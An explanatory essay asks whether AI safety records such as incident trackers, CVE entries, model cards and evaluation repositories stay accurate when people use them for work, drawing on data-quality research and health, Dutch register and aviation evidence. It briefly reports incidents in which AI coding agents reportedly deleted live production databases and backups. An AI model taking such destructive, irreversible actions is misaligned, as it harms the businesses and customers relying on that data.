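# Do AI safety records stay accurate when people use them for more than compliance?

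## What are these safety records, and what makes one accurate?

AI safety records are shared accounts of how AI systems are built, how they fail and how people test them. Incident trackers collect cases of harm. Vulnerability databases list security flaws in software. Model registries catalogue models and their versions, usually with a document describing each model, and evaluation repositories store tests together with the code that runs them. The idea comes from older industries. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) noted that commercial aviation fatalities per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970, and partly credited the shared database where investigators file accidents and near misses.

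Such a record helps only if people can trust it, and many AI records have gaps or are out of date. One proposed remedy is to make records useful to staff. The idea is that people who need a record for their own jobs notice when it is wrong and get it fixed, while a record that exists to satisfy a law or an auditor can become inaccurate without anyone noticing. Testing this idea requires evidence and clear definitions, because "accurate" and "use" can each mean several things.

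### Four kinds of record

In April 2026 Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's entry on the case, *Incident 1469*, contains a short description, a date, three press stories, and a list of who allegedly built the system, who allegedly deployed it and whom it allegedly harmed. An AI incident is an event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused harm or nearly did, so the entry records what people have reported and uses words like "reportedly" and "alleged".

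Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide where it belongs. The database's *About* page credits the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 for all anonymous submitters together and 93 for the next named contributor. The nonprofit behind the database, the Responsible AI Collaborative, is funded by donations, grants and sponsorship, and the Digital Safety Research Institute provides engineers. The database lists system architects, product developers, public relations managers, researchers and the general public as its readers. An entry should change when new information comes out, such as a further report or a reply from the company. *Incident 1152*, about a Replit coding agent that deleted a customer's database in July 2025, has five reports, including one filed as a post-incident response.

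Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE, is the public list that gives each known software flaw an identifier. MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) is the entry for a flaw in Ray, an open-source framework for running AI workloads. The flaw lets an attacker who can reach Ray's job submission interface over a network run any code on the machines behind it. Anyscale, which develops Ray, rejects the finding, saying it never meant Ray to run outside a strictly controlled network, so the entry is tagged "disputed".

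MITRE, the US nonprofit that maintains the CVE list, wrote this entry itself. According to NIST, the US standards agency, MITRE shares the job of assigning identifiers with authorised vendors and researchers, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). Other bodies then add severity scores, affected-product names and weakness types, a step that practitioners call enrichment. NIST does this in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also enriched the Ray entry, scoring the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10.

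CISA also pays for the programme, under a contract with MITRE that nearly lapsed in 2025. Brumfield (2026), in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and that the money now appears to come from a protected line of CISA's budget. The CVE Consumer Working Group, which represents people who use the data, counted 41 roles and 45 distinct tasks among these users in its draft *Development Process and Validation Gates*. For them, a newly affected version, a fix, an attack or a change in the vendor's position should each prompt an update to the record.

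A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its purpose, data, performance and limits. One example is the card for a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, that labels sentences as positive or negative. Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest public registry of models, developed DistilBERT and pays for the card. In March 2022 someone on Twitter used India and Iraq as examples to show that the model gave biased ratings to a neutral sentence about where a film was shot. The card now lists this bias.

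*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a report of the same bias from the AI Vulnerability Database, an open list of reports from contributors. The report is numbered as a 2025 entry, about three years after the tweet. Developers read model cards to choose a model, and auditors read them to check one. Retraining, a new version or a newly found limit should trigger a revision of the card.

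Inspect Evals is a shared collection of tests for language models. Its entry for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, contains code that fetches the questions, gives them to a model and scores the answers. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire explained that the UK's AI Security Institute launched the collection with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Outside contributors wrote many of the tests. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the collection and accepts code only from people it has approved beforehand, according to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0*.

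The maintainers have sought donations on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects. Their appeal, *Inspect Evals*, names the UK institute, its US counterpart CAISI and the evaluator METR among the users. The maintainers have to revisit an entry when someone finds a faulty question or scoring rule, and also when the models change. The AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) for Inspect, the framework the collection runs on, includes an October 2026 fix for runs that failed because the software did not recognise certain Claude models.

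### Completeness, currency and correctness

Completeness measures what share of the entries that belong in a record are there, and what share of each entry's fields are filled in. Currency is how closely the record matches the present state of what it describes. Correctness is whether its statements are true. CISA's *Mandate, Mission, and Momentum* uses nearly the same three terms (completeness, accuracy and timeliness) for the qualities CISA wants to improve in CVE records.

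The Ray entry shows how much the three can differ. MITRE wrote "n/a" in the fields for affected vendor, product and version. A count of blank fields would miss these, so the CVE Consumer Working Group treats values that are present but functionally empty as a separate kind of failure. CISA later added two affected versions, 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, which is correct but very incomplete. GitHub, which keeps its own list of flaws in open-source packages, marks every release up to 2.49.2 as affected, more than a hundred in all. The range appears in OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023), a copy of GitHub's entry in an open database that republishes such records for software to read.

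GitHub's entry was once the worse of the two. In October 2024, *ghsa-6wgj-66m2-xxp2* (2023) listed no affected packages, and GitHub did not review it until September 2025.

The date on a record is a poor guide to whether its contents are current. MITRE last updated its entry in December 2025, and the description covers a login token that customers can switch on from version 2.52.0, but the list of affected versions did not change. CISA's note on exploitation dates from 29 March 2024 and gives the status as "poc", for proof of concept, meaning demonstration code was public but CISA had not recorded active attacks. Yet MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in MITRE's catalogue of attack campaigns, records real attacks that used this flaw between September 2023 and March 2024. The status was already wrong when CISA entered it, and CISA has not changed it.

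GitHub's wider range may also be out of date. It ends at version 2.49.2, but the login token was introduced in 2.52.0, and neither entry covers the releases in between. GitLab's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), on a third list, has the same range, with a note that no solution is available.

The CVE Consumer Working Group writes that "a record is only good or bad relative to someone's use of it". A manager can learn from MITRE's entry whether Ray has a serious flaw, but an engineer who runs version 2.7.0 and wants to know whether to act could get the wrong answer from it. The group's *Task List* also marks some tasks that a CVE record cannot support, however well people maintain it, because it has no place for the information.

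Completeness is the hardest of the three to measure. A reader can test correctness by comparing an entry with the thing it describes, and currency by repeating the comparison later. Completeness is easy to check within an entry, by counting empty fields. Krawczyk and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database has its core fields filled in for nearly all entries, while the optional fields that classify an incident by type of harm or cause are patchy. Measuring coverage, though, would require a list of everything that should be in the records, which nobody has.

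Totals do not show how many records are missing. Krawczyk and colleagues give 1,366 incidents for the AI Incident Database as of March 2026, and Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, reported over 67,000 new CVEs in 2026 by mid-September. Either number could be most of what exists or a small part of it. A few omissions are already known. The CVE Program has a web form for reporting identifiers that people cite in public but that have no record yet, and the AI Incident Database acknowledges that large batches of incidents from two universities still await entry.

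Statisticians can use two overlapping lists to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. If one list has *a* incidents, another has *b*, and *m* appear on both, the estimated total is *a* × *b* ÷ *m*. With invented figures, lists of 1,000 and 800 that share 400 incidents imply a total of 2,000, of which 1,400 are on at least one list. The method assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other, and that assumption fails for AI incident trackers. The PocketOS deletion also appears in the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body, as *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). That monitor collects news stories automatically, and the AI Incident Database relies heavily on the press too. Shared sources increase the overlap, which lowers the estimate, and incidents that no journalist heard about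 will probably be on neither list.

### Working use, compliance and the meanings of "use"

Working use means relying on a record to do a job, such as patching a server, choosing a model or writing a test, rather than to prove compliance. A compliance record is one that people keep mainly because a law, a regulator, an auditor or an internal policy requires it. Many records serve both purposes. A security team may read CVE entries to decide what to patch, then show an auditor the same CVE numbers as proof that it did so. Similarly, one of the people McGregor imagines consulting his database is a risk officer who wants to reduce operational, reputational and compliance risks. When a record used for both purposes is well kept, its quality is therefore weak evidence about which use keeps it that way.

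"Use" can mean four different things here. In some cases, a record's author also relies on it. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute helped build Inspect Evals and runs tests from it, so a broken test makes the institute's own results unreliable.

In other cases, people who did not write the record rely on it and report errors, which a maintainer then fixes. GitLab supports this correction loop with an edit link under each entry, and NIST's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) invites readers to report missing product identifiers. Generality Labs asks anyone who finds a faulty test to upload logs showing the fault. In the PocketOS entry, readers can flag wrong matches in the list of similar incidents, which software compiles by comparing text. The list includes an incident in which a security robot fell into a fountain.

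Security scanners also read these records, comparing the packages on a machine with lists of affected versions, but they can't detect that a list looks too short. CISA marked every Ray version other than the two it listed as "unknown". OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), a machine-readable copy of the CVE entry, keeps those two versions but omits the "unknown" status, so a tool that matches version numbers against that list would raise no alert for 2.7.0. The "disputed" tag also prevented alerts, because many scanners skip entries that carry it, according to VentureBeat's *ShadowRay vulnerability on Ray framework exposes thousands of AI workloads*.

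Finally, someone may need only a record's identifier to act. McGregor admired CVE because its numbers let people in every industry refer to the same flaw, and AI had nothing comparable. GitHub, GitLab, NIST and the researchers who traced the attacks on Ray all use CVE-2023-48022. Because they need a shared number, there is strong pressure to assign one but hardly any to get the record's other fields right.

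### What would count as evidence

The question is whether using records in daily work makes them more complete, current and correct than compliance alone does. Some of the best evidence would come from comparing fields within a single record, because money, staff and legal duties are much the same for all of them. If the fields people work with are in better condition than the fields nobody consults, use is a plausible cause. Corrections that start with a user are also evidence. A small example is the bias note on the DistilBERT card, which began with a tweet. Timing would be evidence too, if a record improved after people began to depend on it and declined after they stopped.

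The claim would be weaker if heavily used fields stayed wrong for years, as Ray's version list has, or if records with few readers stayed accurate because of inspections and fines. It would also be weaker if quality depended only on the budget for editors. Accuracy may also lead to use, rather than the reverse, since people prefer to use records that are already good.

The finding about the AI Incident Database's fields shows how hard these explanations are to separate. Readers search and filter by the core fields, which are nearly always filled in, while Krawczyk and colleagues describe the patchy classifications as underused. This fits the claim, but the way the database is filled in could produce the same pattern by itself. McGregor designed it to capture basic details when a report first enters and left classification to later volunteers.

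## Why might use keep a record accurate?

Well before anyone catalogued AI failures, writers on business data argued that using records keeps them accurate. Bad records were common at the time. Wand and Wang (1994), in *Anchoring Data Quality Dimensions in Ontological Foundations*, cited a 1992 trade report in which more than 60% of 500 medium-sized firms had problems with their data. A few years later, *Data as a Resource*, an article for managers, observed that few companies knew what data they had.

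### Use as feedback

Orr (1996), in *Data Quality and Systems Theory*, proposed that organisations should use their data more to keep it accurate. The argument borrows the idea of feedback from control engineering. A thermostat keeps a room warm by measuring the temperature and switching the heating on or off in response. A database has no such sensor, so its users have to compare its entries with the world. For example, a clerk who posts a letter to an old address learns that the entry is wrong when the letter comes back. If nobody relies on a field, nobody checks it, and it becomes less accurate as the world changes, however carefully someone first entered it.

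This argument is theoretical, and the field evidence for it comes mostly from other people's studies of hospitals and government registers. It can also become circular, because many people define good data as data that suits its users, which makes a record with many satisfied users good by definition. The CVE Consumer Working Group comes close to defining it this way.

Wand and Wang avoid the circle by defining data quality without reference to use. They call data deficient when the view of the world a user gets from the system differs from what the user would see by looking at the world directly. They accept that use matters, but they want quality measures that can be compared across systems with different purposes. Under a definition like theirs, Orr's claim becomes a causal one that can be tested. If it is right, entries that people rely on should match the world more closely than entries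 that nobody reads.

Wand and Wang also describe how a record can fail to match the world. Someone may type the wrong thing or fail to record a later change. Careful entry prevents only the typing mistakes. Feedback from users can catch both kinds of error, and it matters most for unrecorded changes, because those entries were correct when written.

### Who does the work and who benefits

Feedback of this kind works only if the person who notices an error acts on it. *Why CSCW Applications Fail* (Grudin, 1988) gives a reason why many people won't. CSCW, or computer-supported cooperative work, here means software that a group uses together. Companies had invested heavily in it with poor results, and Grudin found that it often required extra work from people who got no direct benefit from it. His later paper, *Groupware and social dynamics* (1994), lists this problem first among eight challenges.

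Grudin's simplest case is automatic meeting scheduling. A manager names the people who should attend, and the software searches their electronic calendars for a time when everyone is free. This works only if all of them keep a calendar. Research by Susan Ehrlich, which Grudin draws on, found that mainly managers and executives kept them, and that their secretaries updated them. Everyone else had little reason to keep one, so the software treated their empty calendars as free time and booked meetings that clashed with their other commitments. The managers' calendars were better kept, but it is hard to say why, because managers both relied on them and had staff to maintain them.

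Project-management software had the same problem on a larger scale. The project manager benefits, while everyone else has to keep the system up to date, which includes entering decisions made in meetings and on the telephone. In one company, an employee who reported a priority problem began to receive automatic requests for progress reports, which would be forwarded to the chief executive. Staff soon stopped reporting such problems. When the software detected that they had stopped using it and alerted the administrator, they wrote programs that opened files from time to time and changed the dates. This satisfied the automatic monitor, but the data was of little use and the company eventually withdrew the system. The story is an anecdote that Grudin heard from Carroll Hall, so it doesn't show how often this happens. It does show that if a check looks only at dates, people can pass it without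 updating the record.

Correcting a record involves the same gap between work and benefit. An engineer who discovers that a security advisory lists the wrong versions has usually found the right ones by then. Reporting the error takes time, and the benefit goes to the next reader. Many readers of a popular record may therefore know about a mistake, but very few report it. People who maintain a record they also use have a stronger incentive to correct it, because they will need the entry again.

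Grudin thought the best solution was to make sure everyone benefits directly, if necessary by adding features for the people who enter the data. He also thought designers should reduce the extra work or reward people for doing it. He criticised the developers of project software for concentrating on how information looked to managers when the harder problem was getting staff to enter it.

He doubted that simply ordering people to do the work would succeed. An organisation may reorganise itself around an expensive computer system, but it will not change everyone's job for each new program. One of his own examples shows that a requirement can succeed, though. Programmers who had never documented their code might once have resented having to start, but by 1988 many accepted it as part of the work because employers had written it into job descriptions and training had made it normal. Documentation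 is a favourable case for such a rule, since the next person to need the notes is usually another programmer.

### Records written for other people

A record that staff use every day can still look incomplete to an outsider. A chapter of Garfinkel's *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), a book on how people make sense of everyday social life, discusses the "good organizational reasons" for bad clinic records. Garfinkel wanted to use a psychiatric clinic's folders to study how it selected patients for treatment, but much of the information he needed was missing. He argued that staff wrote the folders for colleagues who knew the clinic and could fill in what a note left out. The folders also had to show, if anyone asked, that the clinic had dealt with its patients properly. Details that only a future researcher might want took time to write down and didn't help the staff.

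Orr's theory therefore implies only that use should keep accurate the parts of a record that its users need, and only to the standard they need. A field may be empty because staff were careless, or because the information doesn't help any of the people who fill it in. In the second case, making the field compulsory could lead them to enter guesses.

Some records exist largely to persuade outsiders. Trace (2002), in *What is Recorded is Never Simply ‘What Happened’*, discusses research by John Van Maanen and Brian Pentland on the documents that police officers and auditors produce. They found that the impression these documents made generally mattered more to the organisation than whether they helped people remember events or make decisions. In Van Maanen's fieldwork, an officer called Barnes wrote up an incident and passed the reports to his sergeant for approval. The sergeant read each one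 carefully, then advised Barnes to claim that the kick to his face came before he entered the patrol wagon, because otherwise he would face a serious brutality complaint. The sergeant was checking how the report would look to someone investigating Barnes. A review like this can make a record less correct even when the record is complete and on time.

*The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and argues that organisations have made their work more formal so that auditors can examine it. Auditors seldom have time to repeat the work they inspect, so they look at internal controls, the procedures by which an organisation checks itself, and at the documents these produce. An organisation can then pass by showing that it followed a process, even if the process achieved nothing. For a model card, an auditor might confirm that the card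 exists, that someone reviewed it within the past year and that there is text under every heading. A card that describes an older version of the model could pass all three checks.

Audits do not have to work this way. An auditor could compare a sample of entries with the things they describe, which is the kind of feedback Orr wanted from users. Power describes a tendency in auditing, which does not show how many errors a given audit will miss. So when a compliance record turns out to be inaccurate, it matters what its auditors examined.

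Payment requirements can also shape a record. In *When data drive health*, Koopman, Jones and colleagues (2021) traced the history of medical records and argued that what clinics write down often depends on outside requirements, particularly from health insurers. A field that an insurer needs may be filled in even if no doctor or nurse consults it. How well clinics keep that field would then be evidence about the effect of payment, but not much evidence about the effect of working use or the law.

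### A simple model of the correction loop

A simple model can illustrate when users should do better than auditors. Its numbers are invented, and it does not come from the papers discussed here. Suppose correct entries in a database go wrong at a rate *L* per year because the world changes. If *L* is 0.5, an entry stays correct for two years on average, and about 39% of the entries that are correct today will be wrong in a year unless someone fixes them.

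Users get wrong entries fixed at a rate *M* per year:

*M* = uses per year × chance of noticing × chance of reporting × chance of repair

Uses are counted for a single entry. The first chance is that a person who consults a wrong entry notices the error, the second is that someone who notices the error reports it, and the third is that the maintainer fixes the entry in response to a report.

Over time, the share of correct entries, *c*, settles at the level where errors appear as fast as users get them fixed. If correct entries become wrong at rate *L* and users get wrong entries fixed at rate *M*, then *Lc* = *M*(1 − *c*), so *c* = *M* / (*L* + *M*).

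An audit works differently because it corrects many entries at once, then none until the next audit. If an audit corrects every error once every *T* years, the share of entries still correct *t* years after an audit is e^(−*Lt*), and the average share between audits is (1 − e^(−*LT*)) / (*LT*).

With *L* at 0.5, a perfect yearly audit keeps 79% of entries correct on average. Suppose instead that there is no audit and people use each entry 40 times a year. A user has a 0.25 chance of noticing an error and a 0.2 chance of reporting an error they notice, and the maintainer fixes three-quarters of reported errors. *M* is then 40 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.75, or 1.5, and the correct share is 75%, slightly lower than with the yearly audit.

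| Arrangement, with *L* = 0.5 | Average share of entries correct |
|---|---|
| Perfect audit every year | 79% |
| Perfect audit every two years | 63% |
| Yearly audit that finds half of the errors | 56% |
| 40 uses a year, reporting chance 0.2 | 75% |
| 40 uses a year, reporting chance 0.6 | 90% |
| Perfect yearly audit plus 40 uses, reporting chance 0.2 | 86% |

Raising the chance of reporting from 0.2 to 0.6 lifts the correct share to 90%. Tripling the number of users would have the same effect, but adding a visible "report an error" link is probably easier. With these numbers, users keep more entries correct than the perfect yearly audit does once they report about a quarter of the errors they notice. If they report none, *M* is zero and every entry eventually goes wrong, no matter how many people read it.

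The comparison favors auditors. An audit that finds only half of the errors each year keeps the correct share at about 56%, well below what the original users achieve. The kind of audit Power worried about, which checks the paperwork but not the entries, would fix nothing. Combining the original users with an audit that does check the entries gives 86%, better than either alone. The audit corrects errors that users missed or did not report, and the users slow the decline in accuracy between audits.

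By the same formula, different kinds of use add different amounts to *M*. Security scanners add almost nothing, even with millions of uses, because their chance of noticing an error is close to zero. A user who can also edit the entry adds far more per use than an outsider. If such users always report the errors they notice, and the other chances stay the same, eight of their uses a year add as much as 40 uses by outsiders.

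An average rate of use can hide entries that nobody opens. Suppose people use half of the entries 80 times a year and never open the rest, so the average is still 40. In the popular half, 86% of entries are correct, but the unused half eventually becomes entirely wrong, which lowers overall accuracy to 43%. Users would not know this, because they only open the popular entries. A perfect yearly audit would keep both halves 79% correct. In the model, audits are therefore especially useful for entries that people seldom need, which may include rare but serious failures.

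Records are harder to keep accurate when their subject changes faster. If an entry goes wrong after six months on average instead of two years, *L* is 2, and accuracy is only about 43% with either the yearly audit or the original users. Records of AI models may be closer to this case because developers update the models often.

Real users also differ from the ones in the model. They may all miss the same subtle error, so the fortieth reader would help much less than the first. Several may notice a mistake and each assume that someone else has reported it. Some reports will be wrong, and a small team may fix a smaller share of errors as reports pile up. Each of these problems would make use less helpful than it is in the model, and heavy use can distort a record in other ways.

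### Wrong entries and missing entries

The model's main limit is that it covers only existing entries. A reader can find an error in an entry by comparing it with the world, but has nothing to compare when the entry is missing. An engineer who searches a vulnerability database for a software package and gets no results may conclude that the package has no known flaws, but the search would also return nothing if nobody had recorded them. Grudin's meeting scheduler had the same problem because it treated an empty calendar as a free day.

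A missing entry can also leave the records around it looking normal. Wand and Wang describe an investment firm that trades on several stock markets and keeps a separate set of records for each. If trades take place on two markets and only one reaches the system, someone who reviewed each set of records separately would find no sign of a problem. The combined position that the records show would also be possible, but false.

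They use "incomplete" more narrowly, for a system whose design cannot represent something, such as a customer database that can't store addresses outside the United States. A user with a foreign customer will notice the problem at once but can't fix it with an ordinary correction, because someone has to redesign the form.

People notice a missing record when they can't work without it. Berg and Bowker (1996), in *The Multiple Bodies of the Medical Record*, imagine an oncologist who starts a shift on a Dutch hospital ward and meets a patient, Mr Wood, without having his record. She can question him, examine him and guess that his cancer has returned. But she would excuse herself and do nothing further until she had seen his file of about 120 pages. If it is missing, she has to find it or get someone to reconstruct it.

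The hospital also makes some smaller gaps easy to see. Mr Wood's temperature chart divides each day into eight-hour periods, and nurses take his temperature and pulse in each one. A missed reading leaves an obvious blank because the number of readings is set in advance. Even so, the rows for bleeding time and the specific gravity of his urine were empty on the chart that Berg and Bowker reproduce. Perhaps nobody treating him needed those measurements, which would fit Garfinkel's explanation, but we can't tell from the chart alone.

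Most AI incidents have no expected slot like this. Suppose that 1,000 incidents belong in a tracker but only 600 have entries. If 75% of those entries are correct, the tracker describes 450 of the 1,000 incidents correctly. Better error reporting could raise the share of correct entries to 90%, but that would increase the total only to 540, and even perfect entries would limit it to 600. Adding the 400 missing incidents with the original 75% accuracy would increase it to 750. An auditor who samples existing entries would also miss the gap. To find it, the auditor needs to compare the tracker with a separate source, such as a company's internal incident log.

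This suggests that using a record for work should do more to keep its entries correct and up to date than to make it complete, except where people need an entry before they can continue. For example, a software vendor that wants to announce a flaw under a CVE number has to get the number first. But a developer who consults an incident tracker while writing a safety test can finish the test without learning that the tracker never included the most relevant incident.

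## What does evidence from health and government records show?

Orr's theory predicts that a neglected record will improve once people start using it. A health project in Zanzibar, an island region of Tanzania, set out to test this. In 2005 Zanzibar's health information system covered only antenatal care and outpatients at local clinics. Managers did not trust its figures, and separate health programmes collected their own. *Improving quality and use of data through data-use workshops* (Braa, Heywood and Sahay, 2012) called this a vicious cycle in which people made little use of the national data because it was poor, which kept it poor.

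### Workshops in Zanzibar

The project tried to break the cycle by getting district managers to work with their own figures. Every quarter, about seven managers from each of the ten districts met for roughly five days. Each district presented its data on a standard template, and colleagues from other districts criticised the data and found mistakes, sometimes after heated discussion. Denmark's aid agency supported the project, and outside facilitators led the workshops until ministry staff could run most of them alone.

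The only numerical result is for antenatal care coverage, which is the number of women who received care divided by the number who should have. Coverage can't exceed 100%, but Zanzibar's reported figure was 125%. It fell to 75% when participants began using data on each woman's first visit, which suggests that the old figure had counted some women more than once. The new figure is more believable, but Braa and colleagues did not compare it with an independent survey. The error was also unusually easy to spot because the original figure was impossible. If a district had reported 90% when the true figure was 75%, other participants might have had no reason to object.

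Districts also began submitting most forms more regularly, and the system grew to cover all major health programmes and the larger hospitals. Braa and colleagues write that data quality "improved dramatically", but they give no before-and-after percentages for completeness or errors.

Part of the improvement may have come from shortening the forms. Participants realised that nobody was using some of the breakdowns by age, sex and uncommon disease, so the new forms left them out. The reproductive health programme stopped collecting its own data on HIV, immunisation and malaria, which other programmes already covered. Staff can fill in a larger share of a shorter form without being any more careful. As with Garfinkel's clinic folders, the fields that remained were the ones the staff needed.

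The immunisation figures offer a comparison within the same system. According to Braa and colleagues, immunisation data was of good quality because staff had always used it locally. Their chart shows stable trends for two vaccines, but stable figures can still be consistently wrong. The same article mentions that the immunisation programme had to investigate coverage above 100% and found double counting, an error that long use had evidently not removed.

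The project had no control group, and Zanzibar introduced new software with automatic checks, simplified its forms and trained its staff at the same time, with strong backing from the ministry. Braa and colleagues describe their method as action research, in which researchers help bring about the change they study, so they were not neutral judges of it. The workshops also combined using the data with inspecting it, and a manager who has to defend figures in front of colleagues every three months may check them more carefully for that reason alone.

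### Other studies of health data

Evidence from other countries is also limited. *A realist systematic review of evidence from low- and middle-income countries* (Osterman, Shearer and Salisbury, 2021) covered 102 articles on projects that aimed to get health workers to use routine data, mainly on immunisation. Of these, 68 reported research and 34 described promising projects without a formal evaluation. The review concluded that few of the immunisation projects had been rigorously studied. Among the immunisation articles, 22 reported that data became more available, timely or accurate, and five found no effect.

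Osterman and colleagues' ratings of the evidence fit poorly with Orr's theory, because the better-supported method depends less on staff using the data in their work. They found only low-strength evidence that meetings where staff review data together, as in Zanzibar, improve data quality. The evidence for repeated data quality assessments, which are closer to audits, was moderate to high. The ratings reflect confidence that an effect exists, not its size, so meetings may work just as well but have had weaker studies.

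One study they cite, of seven African countries that used the same family of software as Zanzibar, found that using data more created demand for better data, as Braa and colleagues would expect. Another found that staff shortages and a lack of support and feedback undermined the software's effect on data quality in South Africa. Installing the software therefore probably does not fully explain Zanzibar's improvement, although it may have contributed.

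The review also shows how hard it is to tell cause from effect. Osterman and colleagues treat good data as something people must have before they will use it, whereas the Zanzibar project tried to produce good data by having people use it. If good data and use can each lead to the other, a survey that finds better data in districts that use it more cannot show which came first.

### Dutch registers that officials must use

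The Netherlands requires government bodies to use its ten base registries, which are official databases of people, businesses, addresses, vehicles, incomes and other basic facts. Staatsblad's *Wet basisregistratie personen* (2013), the law on the register of residents, requires them to take facts about a person from that register if it holds those facts as "authentic" data. Residents usually do not have to supply the facts again. Officials use the addresses to send out voting cards, collect taxes and pay benefits, so a wrong address can cause problems for several services.

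The same law requires a government body that has reasonable doubt about an authentic entry to tell the municipality that maintains it. In *Gegevensdeling en de terugmeldplicht*, an April 2026 talk on data sharing by municipalities, Hulsen (2026) confirmed that this duty still applied. The interior ministry (BZK) explained how the duty should work in a circular to municipalities, *Wanneer terugmelden van afwijkende gegevens aan de BRP (gerede twijfel)* (2013). A mismatch between the register and the body's own information is usually enough to justify a report. The municipality then has five working days to correct the entry or mark it as under investigation. Companies and other users outside government may report errors but don't have to.

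The law also gives officials a practical reason to report. A body that reports a doubt about an entry no longer has to use that entry, so an official who suspects that an address is wrong can stop relying on it by telling the municipality. This reduces the gap that Grudin described between who does the work and who benefits. Reporting is also fairly easy, because Logius, a government IT agency, offers a service that lets officials send reports from the software they already use.

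Statistics Netherlands checks the register by sending interviewers to people's homes. In *Adreskwaliteit 2021*, Pagen, Bouhuijs and colleagues (2022) compared the register with what residents said at 2,027 addresses. The register listed exactly the right people at 95.2% of addresses. They estimated that 97.4% of registered people had the right address, up from 96.3% in both 2016 and 2018. The other 2.6% would be roughly 450,000 people in a country of about 17.5 million. The increase from 96.3% was larger than chance would explain, but the interviews took place during the pandemic, and Pagen and colleagues wanted another survey to confirm that it would last.

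Digital Government's *2024 Quality Report on System of Base Registries* (2025) still used the 2021 result. It gave 97.4% as the share of address registrations that match reality, but that was the 2021 figure for people. The 2021 figure for addresses was lower.

Other official figures are higher, partly because they come from easier tests. Digital Government's *Quality of base registries remains high* (2026) reported that 99.9% of registered people had a correct link to the separate register of addresses and buildings. A correct link means the two registers agree about the address, but the person may have moved out. *Quality of the Business Register* (2026), from the Chamber of Commerce (KVK), gives several scores for the second half of 2025, each based on a different comparison.

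| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People correctly linked to an address record, 2025 | One register with another | 99.9% |
| Authentic business data, late 2025 | Register with source documents | 99.8% |
| Business data except contact details, late 2025 | Register with the actual situation | 99.5% |
| Registered people at the right address, 2021 | Register with interviews at the address | 97.4% |
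| Addresses with exactly the right people, 2021 | Register with interviews at the address | 95.2% |

The business scores also show why the choice of measure matters. An outside accountant checks a sample of entries every three years, but only against the information that businesses originally submitted, which is the kind of audit that worried Power. KVK relies on its own spot checks to find out whether entries are true. It also scores how up to date the register is by the share of changes it processes on time, which was 95.4% against a target of 98%. KVK counts the time from when a business reports a change, so a company that moved a year ago without reporting it does not lower the score.

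### Why Dutch addresses are still wrong

BZK's *Modernisering Gemeentelijke Basisadministratie persoonsgegevens (GBA)* (2022), a letter to parliament from the responsible minister, lists reasons for wrong addresses in the register. Residents report moves late or not at all, municipalities have backlogs or too few staff to investigate, and officials who use the register report their doubts late or not at all. Because addresses change so often, the letter puts the realistic maximum at 98% correct. Users' reports can therefore solve only part of the problem, and some users don't report even though the law requires it.

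Sometimes people have a reason to keep an entry wrong. Hulsen describes a case where an investigator found that a benefit claimant's partner was living at the claimant's address but was registered elsewhere and refused to change his registration. The municipality had learned his real address, but its registry staff had to ask whether they could lawfully use the investigator's report. Hulsen explains that Dutch municipalities may not routinely share data collected under one law for use under another unless a law requires it. Officials can therefore notice an error and still be unsure how much to pass on.

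Dutch authorities search for address errors as well as taking reports from officials who notice them. A parliamentary paper published by Officiële bekendmakingen describes a national programme that combines these reports with profiles of suspicious addresses, then sends the likely errors to municipalities to investigate. The municipalities' association, VNG, analyses vacancy figures for a similar purpose (*Adres in beeld*, 2026). These methods can find errors in entries that nobody has used recently.

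One change came close to testing whether errors get fixed when people are shown them. In April 2024 the authorities began sharing a list of differences between the register of residents and the register of addresses and buildings. About a year later RvIG (2025), the agency that manages the residents' register nationally, reported that the number of differences had almost halved. The timing suggests that sharing the list led to corrections. But the agency had also started to receive address data that was a few days old instead of four to six weeks old. Some differences may have disappeared only because both registers now showed the same recent changes.

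Residents find it harder than officials do to get errors fixed. In *Grip op gegevens* (2019), the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) retold the case of a woman who for years received fines and tax bills for cars that were not hers. She contacted the tax authority, the vehicle agency and the fines agency, but each checked only its own system for mistakes. In the end, she did not have to pay. The auditors had recommended a central office for such problems in 2014, but five years later there still wasn't one. Wide use had spread the consequences of the error to several agencies, and none of them took responsibility for fixing it.

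The Dutch figures are high for records that change so often, but officials' use of them is only one possible explanation. The law requires residents to report a move within five days, and they need the correct registration to vote and to claim many public services. Municipalities employ staff to maintain the register, and the law requires the bodies that use it to share the cost. In the Business Register, an old entry generally remains legally valid until the business reports a change, so the business has its own reason to keep it current. The registries also have internal checks and outside auditors. Any of these could keep an entry accurate even if the officials who read it never reported a mistake.

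### Near misses in American aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports and created the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

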